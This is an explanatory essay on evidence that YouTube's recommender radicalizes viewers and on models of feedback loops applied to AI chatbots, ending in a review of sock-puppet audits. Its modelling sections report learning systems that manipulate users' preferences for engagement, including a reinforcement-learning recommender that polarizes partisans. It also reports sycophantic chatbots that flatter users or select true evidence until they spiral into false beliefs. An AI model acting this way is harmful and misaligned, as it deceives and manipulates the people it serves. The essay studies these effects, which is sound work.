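# What the evidence on recommender radicalization implies for forecasting feedback loops in AI assistants

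## The claim that recommenders radicalize people, and its use in predictions about chatbots

Recommender radicalization is the idea that software that picks what people watch or read next can lead ordinary users step by step into extreme political views. Most of the debate has been about YouTube. By 2019 the idea was common in the press, and technology writers now draw on the same history to predict how AI chatbots will affect their users.

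A recommender is software that chooses and orders existing items, such as videos or posts, for each user. An assistant, or chatbot, is a conversational AI system that writes its own replies, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Companies may build either to increase engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits. How well the story of YouTube radicalizing its users predicts the effects of chatbots depends on how much of the story was true and how similarly assistants and recommenders work.

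### How a recommender works

YouTube holds billions of videos, too many to score for every visitor. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes a system that first draws up a short list of candidates, partly from what similar viewers watched, and then scores only those. YouTube's 2021 explainer, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, gives the example of a tennis fan who is recommended jazz videos because other people who like the same tennis videos also enjoy jazz.

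A separate model then ranks the candidates by predicting what the user will do with each one. In the 2016 system, this model predicted expected watch time. It was trained on past cases in which users had clicked or ignored a video, with each click weighted by how long the user then watched (Colyer, 2016, *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations*). A click followed by twenty minutes of viewing counted for far more than one followed by ten seconds.

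The site logs what the user watches, or that they watched nothing. This record becomes part of the input to the next predictions, and engineers later retrain the models on all users' logs. This creates a feedback loop, in which the system's output changes the user and the user's changed behaviour alters the next output.

YouTube has changed what its recommender predicts. According to the company, it relied on clicks until 2012, then added watch time because people were clicking on videos that were not what they expected, and views immediately fell by 20%. It later added surveys that ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. Only time spent on videos rated four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime", and another model predicts ratings for the many viewers who never fill in a survey. The claim that the algorithm maximizes engagement is therefore only roughly accurate, and it was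 less accurate in 2021 than in 2012.

The newest recommenders are built more like chatbots. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, now in production at YouTube, that uses a pre-trained language model, the kind that also underlies assistants, to select candidate videos. Engineers give every video a short code and train the model to generate the codes of videos that users clicked, favouring clicks that score well on a handcrafted reward. Snap has launched a similar system for short videos on Snapchat, and *LLM-Based Generative Retrieval for Snapchat Content Recommendation* (2026) measures its success by engagement, reporting a 0.37% rise in viewing time in a live test. Both systems still output pointers to existing items.

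### How an assistant works

An assistant generates its replies instead of selecting them from a catalogue, as a recommender does. Its developers first train a model on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. In preference training, people or models of people then rate alternative replies, and the developers adjust the assistant towards those that score higher. One known failing of assistants trained this way is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Training on user approval can encourage it.

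A chatbot generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so a user's stated opinions can shape its answers within minutes, without any retraining. Many products also have a memory feature that stores facts about the user or retrieves old conversations, and adds them to the model's input in new conversations. Developers can also train later versions on conversations and ratings from earlier versions, much as YouTube's engineers retrain on logs.

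### How the claim arose

Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist then at the University of North Carolina, gave the claim its best-known form. In a 2017 WAMC radio interview, *How YouTube Is Changing Our Viewing Habits*, she had worried about people with a message to push who relied on the recommendation engine to reach the young and gullible. In *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*, a New York Times article, Tufekci (2018) wrote that she was checking quotations in videos of Donald Trump's rallies when YouTube began to recommend and autoplay white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. She opened another account, watched videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, and was recommended left-wing conspiracy theories. Videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons.

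She attributed this to Google's advertising business. People who stay longer see more ads, and the algorithm had apparently promoted content more extreme than what they started with because it kept them watching. She wrote that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century", but added that good data was hard to come by. Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, reported her conclusion for Fortune the next day and called the exercise informal and unscientific.

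Tufekci supported her claim with evidence from Guillaume Chaslot, an engineer who had worked on YouTube's recommender. Google fired him in 2013, citing his performance; he says it was because he pushed too hard for changes. "Watch time was the priority," he told the Guardian (quoted by Katzowitz in the Daily Dot). "Everything else was considered a distraction." YouTube began prioritizing watch time only in 2012, so his inside knowledge covers the first months of that policy. After leaving, he wrote a program that ran a search, opened a video and followed the "up next" suggestions through several layers. Before the 2016 election, it ended on pro-Trump videos far more often than on pro-Clinton ones, whichever side it started from.

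The Guardian's *'Fiction is outperforming reality'* (2018) reports that the program used to collect YouTube's suggestions had no viewing history, a detail that later retellings tend to omit. Its results can reveal a bias in the system as a whole, but they cannot reveal a feedback loop that strengthens around a particular person, because the recommender had no history to adapt to.

One figure made the radicalization claim seem large in scale. In January 2018 Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, said that recommendations drive 70% of the time people spend watching, as Tubefilter's *YouTube Says 70% Of All Watch Time Is Driven By Its Own Recommendations* (2018) reported. The figure measures how people arrived at a video, not what they would have seen, watched or believed without the recommender. Someone who opens YouTube for a particular song and finds it on the homepage adds to the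 70%, even though the recommender only saved them a search.

### YouTube's changes in 2019

On 25 January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend less "borderline" content, its term for videos that come close to breaking its rules. The announcement came a day after a BuzzFeed feature on where the site's recommendations led (Kelleher, 2019, *Up Next*). YouTube gave as examples phony miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat, and false claims about the attacks of 11 September 2001. Human evaluators would rate videos, and a machine learning system would extend their judgments to the rest. The change would affect less than 1% of the site's content and would begin in the United States. YouTube would not remove the videos, and they could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers.

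According to its June 2019 post *Our ongoing work to tackle hate*, YouTube first limited recommendations of supremacist videos in 2017, before Tufekci's article, and views of those videos fell by 80% on average as a result. In the same post, YouTube announced a ban on videos that claim one group is superior in order to justify discrimination, and reported that US views of borderline content from recommendations had dropped by more than 50% since January.

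In December YouTube published a larger figure in *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, crediting more than 30 changes with a 70% average drop in the time Americans spent watching borderline content recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. This is a different statistic from Mohan's 70%. YouTube's comparison is between four weeks in September and October and January, and it excludes viewing that came from subscriptions, searches and links on other sites. YouTube also wrote that borderline content made up a fraction of 1% of US viewing, but The Washington Post noted that the company did not release the underlying figures, such as how much time people still spent on these videos.

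When Chen, Nyhan and colleagues reviewed the history in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2023), nobody outside YouTube had checked the reductions against records of real behaviour. Their paper gives the June figure as a fall in watch time, but YouTube had reported a fall in views.

YouTube disputed this account. When the press reported findings from AlgoTransparency, the website where Chaslot publishes his results, the company told The Next Web (2019) that it could not reproduce them. Chaslot replied that Google could settle the matter by publishing what it recommends. In the 2021 explainer, YouTube also disputed the commercial premise. It reported that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months after it demoted salacious and tabloid content, and that flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average than videos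 that say the earth is round. KQED's *Ex-Employee Says YouTube's Algorithm Favors Conspiracy Theory Videos* reported that Chaslot's analysis had placed the question of whether the earth is flat among the searches the algorithm favoured most. Both findings may be right, since Chaslot was counting recommendations rather than views.

The system changed just as the studies were getting started, so data from 2020 cannot establish what Tufekci encountered in 2016.

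### Echo chambers, rabbit holes and radicalization pathways

Much of the disagreement about YouTube comes from people using one word for different things. In an echo chamber, a user sees mostly content that agrees with their views. A rabbit hole is a series of recommendations that narrows to one kind of content, whether or not that content becomes more extreme. A radicalization pathway is one that leads a user to steadily more extreme content.

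YouTube's January 2019 post gives a clear example of a rabbit hole without politics, in which viewers complained of endless cookie videos after watching one snickerdoodle recipe. Tufekci's example of viewers led from jogging videos to ultramarathon videos describes a pathway. A lifelong conservative who watches one conservative channel every evening lives in an echo chamber, though a recommender may have played no part in creating it.

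The terms used in this debate are older than the systems they describe. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, trace the popular use of "echo chamber" to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in 2001 and "rabbit hole", as a metaphor for investigating things online, to the mid-1990s. They found nearly as many definitions as papers. They recommend dropping the metaphors and measuring what the user is shown, what the user thinks, and what the user engages with.

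### The links in the chain

Put in those terms, the radicalization story is a chain of five links, each of which can fail by itself.

1. The system offers extreme content to someone who was not already watching it. A recommender might instead favour mainstream channels, or keep its extreme suggestions for people who already follow extreme channels.
2. The user takes the offer. People pass over most of what a page puts in front of them.
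3. The user's beliefs change. Plenty of people watch extreme videos out of curiosity, for their work, or to laugh at them.
4. The user's behaviour changes. A convert may subscribe, search for more, share videos or act on the new beliefs offline; someone whose views have shifted a little may do none of this.
5. The system learns from the changed behaviour and makes a more extreme offer. The user's other interests can dilute the signal, and a demotion rule like YouTube's can block it.

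A runaway loop needs all five links, but a single video that converts a viewer has already caused harm by the third. Stray and colleagues point out that extremist groups have long used fixed "educational" curricula, which change students without adapting to them.

Tufekci's test bears on the first link. She supplied the second herself by following the site's recommendations, and the videos alarmed her, but she showed no sign of being persuaded by them. Chaslot's program followed every recommendation automatically and had no beliefs to change. It was an early audit, a test that feeds a system controlled inputs from outside and records what it returns. Many later audits use sock puppets, which are automated accounts that imitate users, and the results of those audits conflict. Testing the third link requires evidence about real people's beliefs. The extremity of a belief, which is how far it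 lies from the middle, can change separately from its certainty, which is how sure the person is of it.

A null finding, where a study detects no effect, does not disprove a link either, because it rules out only effects large enough for that study to detect. Stray and colleagues suggest that the usual study designs could miss a real effect if it is limited to a few people and obscured by the average, or if it accumulates slowly over years.

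The software is only part of the causal chain. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* treats a platform's effects as the joint product of its design and its users' behaviour, with content creators adapting to both. The Social Science Research Council excerpted an early dissent, *All YouTube, Not Just the Algorithm, is a Far-Right Propaganda Machine*, whose title states its thesis.

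### Stuart Russell's version

A stronger version of the story entered AI safety, the field concerned with keeping capable AI systems from doing harm. In *Human Compatible*, the Berkeley computer scientist Russell (2019) uses it to warn about machines that pursue badly chosen objectives. He considers a system that maximizes click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what it presents. The obvious strategy is to present things the user likes, but Russell argues that a better one is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", because it is easier to select items that a predictable user will click. He says that people with extreme political views are more predictable in what they click, so the algorithm learns to alter the user's mind. He lists the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of NATO among the consequences.

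Russell's mechanism differs from Tufekci's, in which extreme content attracts more attention immediately. He argues that the changed person clicks more later, so the system could gain clicks overall even by showing items that do poorly today. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a moderate clicks on 5% of whatever appears and a committed partisan clicks on 10% of partisan items. Turning the moderate into a partisan would double the click rate, which would make up for a few weeks of poor results. Training a system only to win the next click doesn't reward it for that later gain. The system may still shift people's politics by accident, if the items most likely to get the next click happen to be the ones that shift them.

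*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing...*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a sophisticated enough system would behave as Russell describes but doubts that current ones do. It argues that people are hard to change, so any gain from making them more predictable would be lost in noise and be much smaller than the gain from serving their existing tastes. The post also distinguishes changed preferences from new information, since a viewer who discovers a channel and then watches all of it may have the same preferences as before. A reply cites a Facebook experiment that used reinforcement learning, a method that can account for a choice's later results, to decide when to send notifications. This is some evidence of planning ahead, though over a short horizon and for a different task.

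The objection seems right, though limited. Russell gives a reason to expect a particular kind of optimizer to manipulate people, but the book's opening chapter applies this to world events without showing that the optimizers in use were of that kind. In his later essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he is more cautious about the consequences, which "may be contributing" to polarization, but he still says the algorithms learn to manipulate people.

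### From YouTube to chatbots

By 2026, writers routinely compared AI assistants to social media. In *AI Chatbots and Trust*, Schneier (2026) fears that governments will fail to regulate chatbots as they failed to regulate social media, with worse results, and he calls sycophancy "a design decision by the companies". Ishtiaque Ahmed, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told NPR that chatbots and social media both hold people through "addictive, personalized feedback loops" (carried by WYSU, 2026). Fortune (2026) discussed chatbot flattery alongside a Los Angeles jury's finding that Meta and YouTube were liable for harms to children. OpenAI itself conceded in May 2025, as quoted in Time, that an earlier model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

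These comparisons borrow different parts of the original story. The Los Angeles verdict concerned harm to children, and Ahmed's remark is about what keeps people coming back; neither requires anyone's political views to change. The complaint about flattery even reverses part of Tufekci's account, since her recommender offered content more extreme than the viewer's position, while a flatterer matches the user's position. This difference can be measured as the gain, which is how extreme the system's response is relative to the user's current position. The loop escalates when the gain is above 1 and moderates when it is below 1. Tufekci's complaint that you are never "hard core" enough for YouTube describes a gain above 1. An assistant that simply agrees has a gain of exactly 1, which by itself would leave a user's views unchanged, though perhaps more firmly held.

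Anyone who bases a forecast about assistants on evidence from YouTube therefore has to determine which of the five links researchers have shown to hold for recommenders, and whether assistants have those links too.

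## Mathematical models of systems that learn from the people they influence

A little algebra shows what the gain does over many rounds. Put a user on a line, at distance x from the middle. The system responds with something at g·x, where g is the gain, and the user moves a fraction a of the way towards it. The user's new position is

x + a(gx − x) = x(1 + a(g − 1)).

This is only an illustration, since a person's politics can't be reduced to a position on a line. Suppose the user moves a tenth of the way each round (a = 0.1) for 50 rounds. A gain of 1.2 multiplies x by 1.02 per round, and by about 2.7 over all 50. A gain of 0.8 reduces x to about 0.36 of its starting value. With a gain of 1, the user stays put, so agreement alone does not make a position more extreme.

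A system that always agrees with a user doesn't stop other influences from moving them either. Suppose a user's friends push them outwards by 0.01 each round. A system with a gain of 0.8 pulls the user back harder the further out they go, and the two forces balance at x = 0.5. A system with a gain of 1 agrees with the user wherever they are and never pulls them back, so the friends' influence accumulates without limit.

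The formula also assumes that people have no attachment to the views they started with. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) uses a standard model in which each new opinion is 90% the latest influence and 10% the user's original view. With this attachment added to the formula, the user who faces a gain of 1.2 stops at about 1.22 times the starting position, and opinions grow without limit only if the gain is above about 2.1. The same software could therefore radicalize people or shift them slightly, depending on how firmly they hold their original views.

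### Recommenders that follow the user

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) prove that a user's interest in an item will move arbitrarily far from where it began if the system keeps showing the item and if interest always has some chance of rising further once high and of falling further once low. In their simulation, interest rises by a small fixed amount each time the user clicks on the item and falls by the same amount each time the user refuses it, and higher interest makes a click more likely. The simplest version of their model is the gain formula with a constant term added.

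The simulation included five recommenders, each choosing five items at a time from 100 for 5,000 steps. The one that knew which items would take hold fastest moved users' interests most quickly. Two standard learning algorithms were slower, and random selection was slowest, but even with random selection, interests kept moving further from where they started. In this model, the recommender affects only the speed of this drift, because the tendency to drift comes from the user.

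The best remedies were to keep recommending random items and to keep adding new ones. But a little randomness could backfire. Adding slight noise to a recommender that always served the user's current favourites exposed it to faster-growing interests that it would otherwise have missed.

No item in this model is more extreme than any other, and an interest in baking can keep growing just as an interest in militias can. The model therefore describes a rabbit hole rather than a radicalization pathway, which requires content with political positions. Davidson and Ye include such content in a simulation of 500 users over 1,000 rounds, with a recommender that weighs each user's past likes and watch time against what is popular with everyone.

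The result depends heavily on how many stances the available content covers. With only two, one at each extreme, users moved strongly towards the extremes. With three to nine, a single item, often a neutral one, tended to go viral, and opinions gathered around it. With 11 or more, opinions barely moved, because the recommender could find everyone something close to what they already thought. This explains why two earlier models gave different results. Rossi and colleagues (2021) allowed only the two extremes and found radicalization, while Lanzetti and colleagues (2023) allowed every position and found no change in the overall spread of opinion.

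Even with 21 stances available, a mostly moderate population became more extreme when Davidson and Ye made the recommender stick more strictly to what it expected each user to engage with. The average squared distance from the middle rose by about 69%. A population that was already divided became slightly less so. These results follow partly from the model's assumption that extreme content has appeal. In its formula for watch time, people with strong views watch more of the strong content on their own side, while everyone watches half of anything neutral.

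*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) begins with an experiment in which 432 Americans saw lists of ten news articles, clicked on one, and said whether they would like or share it. About half of the people with extreme views said they would, compared with 30% to 40% of moderates and centrists. People with extreme views therefore have more influence over what everyone else sees when a popularity ranking rewards likes and shares.

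The researchers simulated this loop and then ran it with 1,534 new participants, whose clicks and likes reordered the list for whoever came next. In one version, everyone shared a ranking based on clicks alone. In the other, left, centre and right each had their own ranking, and a like or share raised an article's popularity a hundred times as much as a click. Left- and right-leaning participants clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often in the second version, mostly in place of centrist news. Centrists' clicks did not change significantly.

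Nobody's opinions have to change for this loop to work. Committed users push an article up the list, and milder users on the same side click on it because it is near the top. The experiment supports the first two steps, the offer and the click, but did not test the third. It also used an extreme setting for likes and only three separate rankings for each topic and version, which is too few for a significant result when each ranking counts as one observation. The experiment changed personalization and the reward for likes together, so only the simulations can separate their effects. In the simulations, personalization had the larger effect on polarization.

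### Recommenders that gain by changing the user

Russell's argument seemed not to apply to recommenders trained only to win the next click. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how the incentive to change users can arise anyway. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in its own inputs, for instance by changing its users. The incentive to cause it is "hidden" if it exists but the training method gives the system no way to learn from it.

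The experiments used population-based training, a common technique that runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still trains only on immediate accuracy, but a learner that happens to have made its users more predictable scores better at the next comparison and so gets copied.

In a toy news recommender with 20 learners, this selection made users' interests drift faster and further. Some drift was inevitable because, in the simulation, showing users an article always increases their interest in its topic. The extra drift appeared only among learners more than 60% accurate; below that level, selection was associated with less drift than usual. An attempted fix moved learners between groups of users so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simplest tests but failed in the news recommender.

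The finding weakens this objection to Russell, but it does not show that any real platform behaves this way. A company runs a similar selection process when it tests several versions of its product for a month and keeps the one with the best retention, even if every version only predicts the next click.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-authored, simulates users whose tastes move towards whatever they expect the system to serve. Users with certain tastes choose less randomly, which makes them easier to satisfy. The paper compares a short-sighted recommender with one explicitly trained by reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over the whole interaction. Both pushed users towards those more predictable tastes, but the second did so much more strongly.

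The planner scored 7.49 for engagement and the short-sighted system 5.71. Judged by the tastes users had at the start, the same recommendations scored 1.99 for the short-sighted system and −0.08 for the planner, so the planner's recommendations had no value by users' original tastes. A penalty for shifting tastes raised the planner's score on this second measure to 6.21 and cut its engagement to 5.28. The paper calls the drop in engagement slight. Engagement was only about 8% below the short-sighted system's, but it was 30% below the unpenalized planner's, which a company would notice.

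Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, apply the idea to politics. Their recommender makes 30 suggestions to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They assume, citing experiments on social media users, that showing partisans the other side's content makes them more likely to click on their own side's. The algorithm learned to exploit this effect. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring which side a user was on and the second quarter showing them content from the opposing side. For the rest of the session it showed them their own side's content, which they were now more likely to click on. It could not polarize centrists, so it showed them what they liked.

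This is nearly the reverse of what Tufekci described, since the recommender radicalizes people by annoying them. The manipulation also gained the system little, since a crude rule that recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with whichever source had done best got similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more worrying, because training kept arriving at the manipulative strategy although a harmless one was nearly as good. It also means a company could give up the manipulation and lose little.

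Both simulations included a way to change users and a reward for doing so. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose their set-up so that manipulation would be rewarded, and that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation happens in practice. The simulations show that an ordinary learning algorithm will find such an opportunity without anyone telling it to look for one.

### A rational user and a flattering chatbot

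Some chatbot users have become certain of outlandish beliefs over long conversations, a pattern known as delusional spiraling. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues ask whether this could happen to an ideal Bayesian, a perfect reasoner who revises beliefs by the rules of probability. The paper follows earlier work showing that such reasoners can polarize and form echo chambers, including Madsen and colleagues' *Large networks of rational agents form persistent echo chambers* (2018).

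The user wants to know whether a claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe. In the model, the claim is true, and she starts out thinking it has a 50% chance of being true. Each round has four steps.

1. She states an opinion, choosing it at random in proportion to her beliefs. At 70% confidence in a view, she voices it 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
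3. The bot reports one of them. An impartial reply picks at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic reply says whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, whether or not it is true.
4. She updates her belief, on the assumption that the bot is impartial.

The share of sycophantic replies ranged from none to all across the simulations, with 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. A conversation counted as a catastrophic spiral if the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened without sycophancy. It happened in half of the conversations when every reply was sycophantic, because the bot's replies then carried no information about the world and reinforced whichever opinion the user happened to voice first. Even at 10% sycophancy, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial bot.

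A bot that made random false claims also misled some users, but fewer than the sycophantic bot at every setting. Only the sycophantic bot created feedback, because its claims depended on what the user had just said.

This is compatible with the gain model, in which agreement alone changes nothing, because this bot supplies evidence along with its agreement. The user becomes more confident in the same claim rather than moving to a more extreme one.

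### Why true statements are not enough

Preventing a chatbot from saying anything false is an incomplete remedy, because it can still choose which truths to mention. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a supplement improves sleep and asks a chatbot about it. The chatbot describes five real studies in which people who took the supplement slept better. The user judges each result to be twice as likely if the supplement works as if it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of 2. The odds start at 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43, and doubling them five times gives about 13.7, which is a probability of 93%.

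If the chatbot selected favourable studies, and the literature is large enough to contain five of them whether or not the claim is true, this user has learned nothing about the claim. The correct likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability should still be 30%. The studies were real and the arithmetic was right, and the user's only mistake was to treat studies chosen for being favourable as a representative sample.

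Selected evidence is more misleading when there is more to select from. In the model of Chandra and colleagues, one randomly chosen item has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If a bot looks for support among two items and finds some, the correct ratio falls to about 1.3. With ten items it would be about 1.006, which is practically worthless, but a trusting user would still count it as 1.5. An assistant trained on a large part of everything ever written has far more than ten items to choose from on most questions.

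The truthful bot has only two items of evidence to choose from, and it caused fewer spirals than the bot that could lie. Spirals still became more common as sycophancy increased. When the user voices the false belief, a fully sycophantic but truthful bot can support it with a true item 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial bot. While she is undecided, she also voices the true belief half of the time, so most of the evidence she gets still favours the truth. Once she is more than about 71% sure of the falsehood, she voices it so often that most replies support it. She can pass that point if, by chance, she gets three more misleading items than accurate ones early on.

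The other remedy is to warn people. In the model, a warned user knows exactly how a sycophantic bot behaves but not how often this one is sycophantic, which she infers as she goes along. She spiralled much less often. Heavy sycophancy hardly fooled her, because she recognised it from the constant agreement and stopped listening. She was still at risk when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. Such a bot is informative most of the time, so she was right to keep listening, but this occasionally misled her.

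Even with both remedies, spirals were more common than with an impartial bot once at least 20% of replies were sycophantic. The truthful bot was more dangerous for this informed user than the lying one. The paper's suggested explanation is that selected facts leave fewer statistical traces than invented ones.

They describe their results as an upper limit on how well real people could resist. That seems too strong, because the simulated user has no other source of information, while a real one may ask a doctor or forget half of what the chatbot wrote. A real user may also be too stubborn to update at all, which is irrational but would protect them here.

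*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) includes some of this resistance. Its model multiplies how strongly the bot echoes the user by how much the user enjoys flattery, and the user's tendency to return to an open mind counteracts the product. Below a threshold, the user becomes undecided again. Above it, the user can settle into being either confidently right or confidently wrong, and a slight initial leaning can determine which. The loop breaks if either factor is zero. Strong and authentic outside evidence can also tip a deluded user back. The paper uses no data from real users, so it doesn't establish which side of the threshold most people are on.

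### Loops through training data

A slower loop forms when people absorb an assistant's answers and repeat them in their own writing, and developers train the next assistant on that writing. "The Lock-in Hypothesis: Stagnation by Algorithm" (Qiu et al., 2025) concerns loops of this kind. The stagnation in its title is quite different from extremism.

Stagnation could come about in a simple case where every assistant gives everyone the population's average opinion, and each new generation of models moves people a tenth of the way towards it. The average never changes, but after ten generations the differences between people have shrunk to about 35% of their original size. If the average was wrong at the start, fewer people are left to point that out. A sycophantic assistant would preserve these differences, because it gives each person their own opinion back.

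Krueger and colleagues point out that any system trained on human feedback can also improve its score by changing what people like. For example, an assistant that accustomed its users to praise could earn higher ratings for praising them. As with recommenders, this would happen only if the training process rewarded delayed effects, either directly or through selection between versions.

### Predictions that data can test

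None of these models can show how large or how common an effect is, because the modeller sets the most important number, how far a single exposure moves a person. Real data can still contradict the models' predictions.

- If a recommender's gain is above 1, its suggestions should become more extreme the further someone follows them. Audits are well suited to detecting this. An automated account that accepts every suggestion moves all the way to each new item (a = 1), so if the recommender goes by the last video alone, a gain of just 1.2 would multiply extremity about sixfold in ten steps. Audits of YouTube have mostly failed to find such a drift with depth.
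- If interests run away as Jiang and colleagues describe, the range of topics a person watches should narrow with use, and more slowly on platforms that keep introducing new material. This could happen without any drift towards extremes.
- If recommenders profit from changing people, those trained on long-term engagement should shift users more than those trained on the next click. The strategy that Kasirzadeh and Evans found would also leave a distinctive trace, with partisans seeing a lot of opposing content early on that they rarely click.
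- If the loop runs through popularity, giving likes and shares less weight should reduce clicks on extreme content even when nobody's opinions change.
- If an assistant selects evidence to please, two people who lean opposite ways should get different facts in answer to the same question. Their certainty should grow with the length of the conversation, even if every statement the assistant makes is true.

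In the model of Chandra and colleagues, users start out identical and then split, some becoming sure of the truth and others of the falsehood. With a fully sycophantic bot, the two groups are equally large, so the average belief stays at 50% while almost everyone becomes certain. A study that reported only the average change would find no effect.

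## Audits of recommendations with automated accounts and instructed users

A researcher auditing a recommender has to supply what a real viewer would: a viewing history and a way of choosing among the videos offered. Chaslot's program had no history and took every suggestion. Later auditors trained automated accounts on political videos, copied the viewing of real people, or gave volunteers a rule for which suggestion to click. Some concluded that YouTube's recommendations are biased towards a user's politics, others that they moderate what the user watches. They disagree mostly because they compared the recommendations with different things.

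### Accounts with no history

Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019), in *Algorithmic Extremism*, collected the recommendations that YouTube showed to an anonymous visitor with no watch history. They covered 816 channels, nearly all with more than 10,000 subscribers, that devoted over 30% of their content to American politics or culture. Ledwich, Zaitsev and a volunteer each spent an average of more than 60 hours watching the channels and sorting them into groups such as "Partisan Left", "Conspiracy" and "White Identitarian". They used each channel's views to estimate how often people saw each recommendation.

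Mainstream centre-left channels sent 51% of their recommendations to one another, 18.2% to the Partisan Left group and 11% to the Partisan Right, where Fox News benefited most. White identitarian and conspiracy channels got almost no traffic from recommendations. Ledwich and Zaitsev rejected the claims that YouTube favours right-wing content, that it exposes people to more extreme videos than they would otherwise seek out, and that it leads mainstream viewers to the far right. They found partial support for a fourth claim, that recommendations keep viewers of radical content among similar videos. They concluded that, overall, the algorithm "actively discourages" people from visiting extremist content.

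Critics immediately objected to the design. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told Quartz that it rested on a flawed premise. In *A critique of “Algorithmic Extremism”*, McCann rewrote the abstract of Ledwich and Zaitsev's paper so that every conclusion applied only to new and anonymous viewers. Ledwich and Zaitsev had argued that YouTube was unlikely to use vastly different criteria for people with accounts, but they also reported seeing recommendations become more finely tuned after each video watched.

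McCann's version seems right. The audit is decent evidence that YouTube did not push extreme channels at newcomers in 2019, but like Chaslot's program, it can't test for a feedback loop. The simulations that Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues ran alongside their study of commenters in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019) can't test for one either.

### Trained accounts

A trained sock puppet is an automated account that first watches a set of videos so that the recommender can adapt to them. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content*, an early experiment of this kind, covered YouTube, Reddit and Gab, and found that only YouTube promoted extreme content to accounts that had engaged with far-right material.

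Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, worked on a far larger scale, with 100,000 sock puppets. They scored each video by who had shared it on Twitter. If the people who tweeted it followed R well-known right-wing figures and L left-wing ones, its slant was

(R − L) / (R + L),

which runs from −1 to +1. With 16 right-wing follows and 4 left-wing ones, a video would score 0.6, just enough to count as "very right". Each account watched 100 random videos from one of five bands, from very left to very right, for 30 seconds each. The researchers recorded its homepage, then opened one of the training videos and accepted the "up next" suggestion 20 times in a row, as autoplay would.

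The homepages strongly favored videos that agreed with the account's politics. The first video was very right 65.5% of the time for very-right accounts and very left 58% of the time for very-left accounts. Across the first eight videos, these figures fell to 48% and 33.6%. Very-left accounts still got a right-leaning video in first place about 16% of the time, and very-right accounts got a left-leaning one about 8% of the time.

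Following successive recommendations added little to this. For very-right accounts, the share of very-right videos was 70% above its starting level after one step, but only 37% above it after 20 steps. Haroon and colleagues treat the 37% increase as a sign that congeniality grows with continued use, although a self-reinforcing loop would not produce a peak at the first step. Very-left accounts showed no lasting increase.

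Over the 20 steps, the average slant barely changed, moving from +0.77 to +0.79 for very-right accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left ones. If the change compounded, the gain would be between 1.001 and 1.003 per step. However, the measure averages only the videos in the account's own band, so a very-right account's score had to stay between 0.6 and 1, and a centrist account's drift to the far right would not have registered. The result is good evidence against a steep rise in extremity among people already near the extremes, but much weaker evidence about moderates.

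Haroon and colleagues also counted, for accounts of every political leaning, recommendations of channels that earlier researchers had listed as radical, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic. These made up 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and peaked at 2.5% at the tenth. Still, 36.1% of accounts received at least one, ranging from 32% of left and centre accounts to 40% of very-right ones.

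A small share of problematic recommendations can reach many accounts because each account receives dozens of recommendations. The paper's totals average about 0.9 problematic recommendations per account. If these were spread at random, roughly 60% of accounts would receive at least one. Only 36.1% did, so the problematic recommendations were clustered, at about two and a half per affected account.

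The list of problematic channels is broad enough to include socialist channels, religious conservative channels, and Ledwich and Zaitsev's "Anti-SJW" group, made up of critics of social-justice politics. The two largest channels in that group both belonged to the podcaster Joe Rogan, so a recommendation of a Rogan interview counts the same as one of a QAnon video. Problematic channels are also undercounted, because the lists become less complete as the trail goes on. At the first step, 37.9% of the recommended channels appeared somewhere in the earlier researchers' catalogues, problematic or not, and by the last step 21.6% did.

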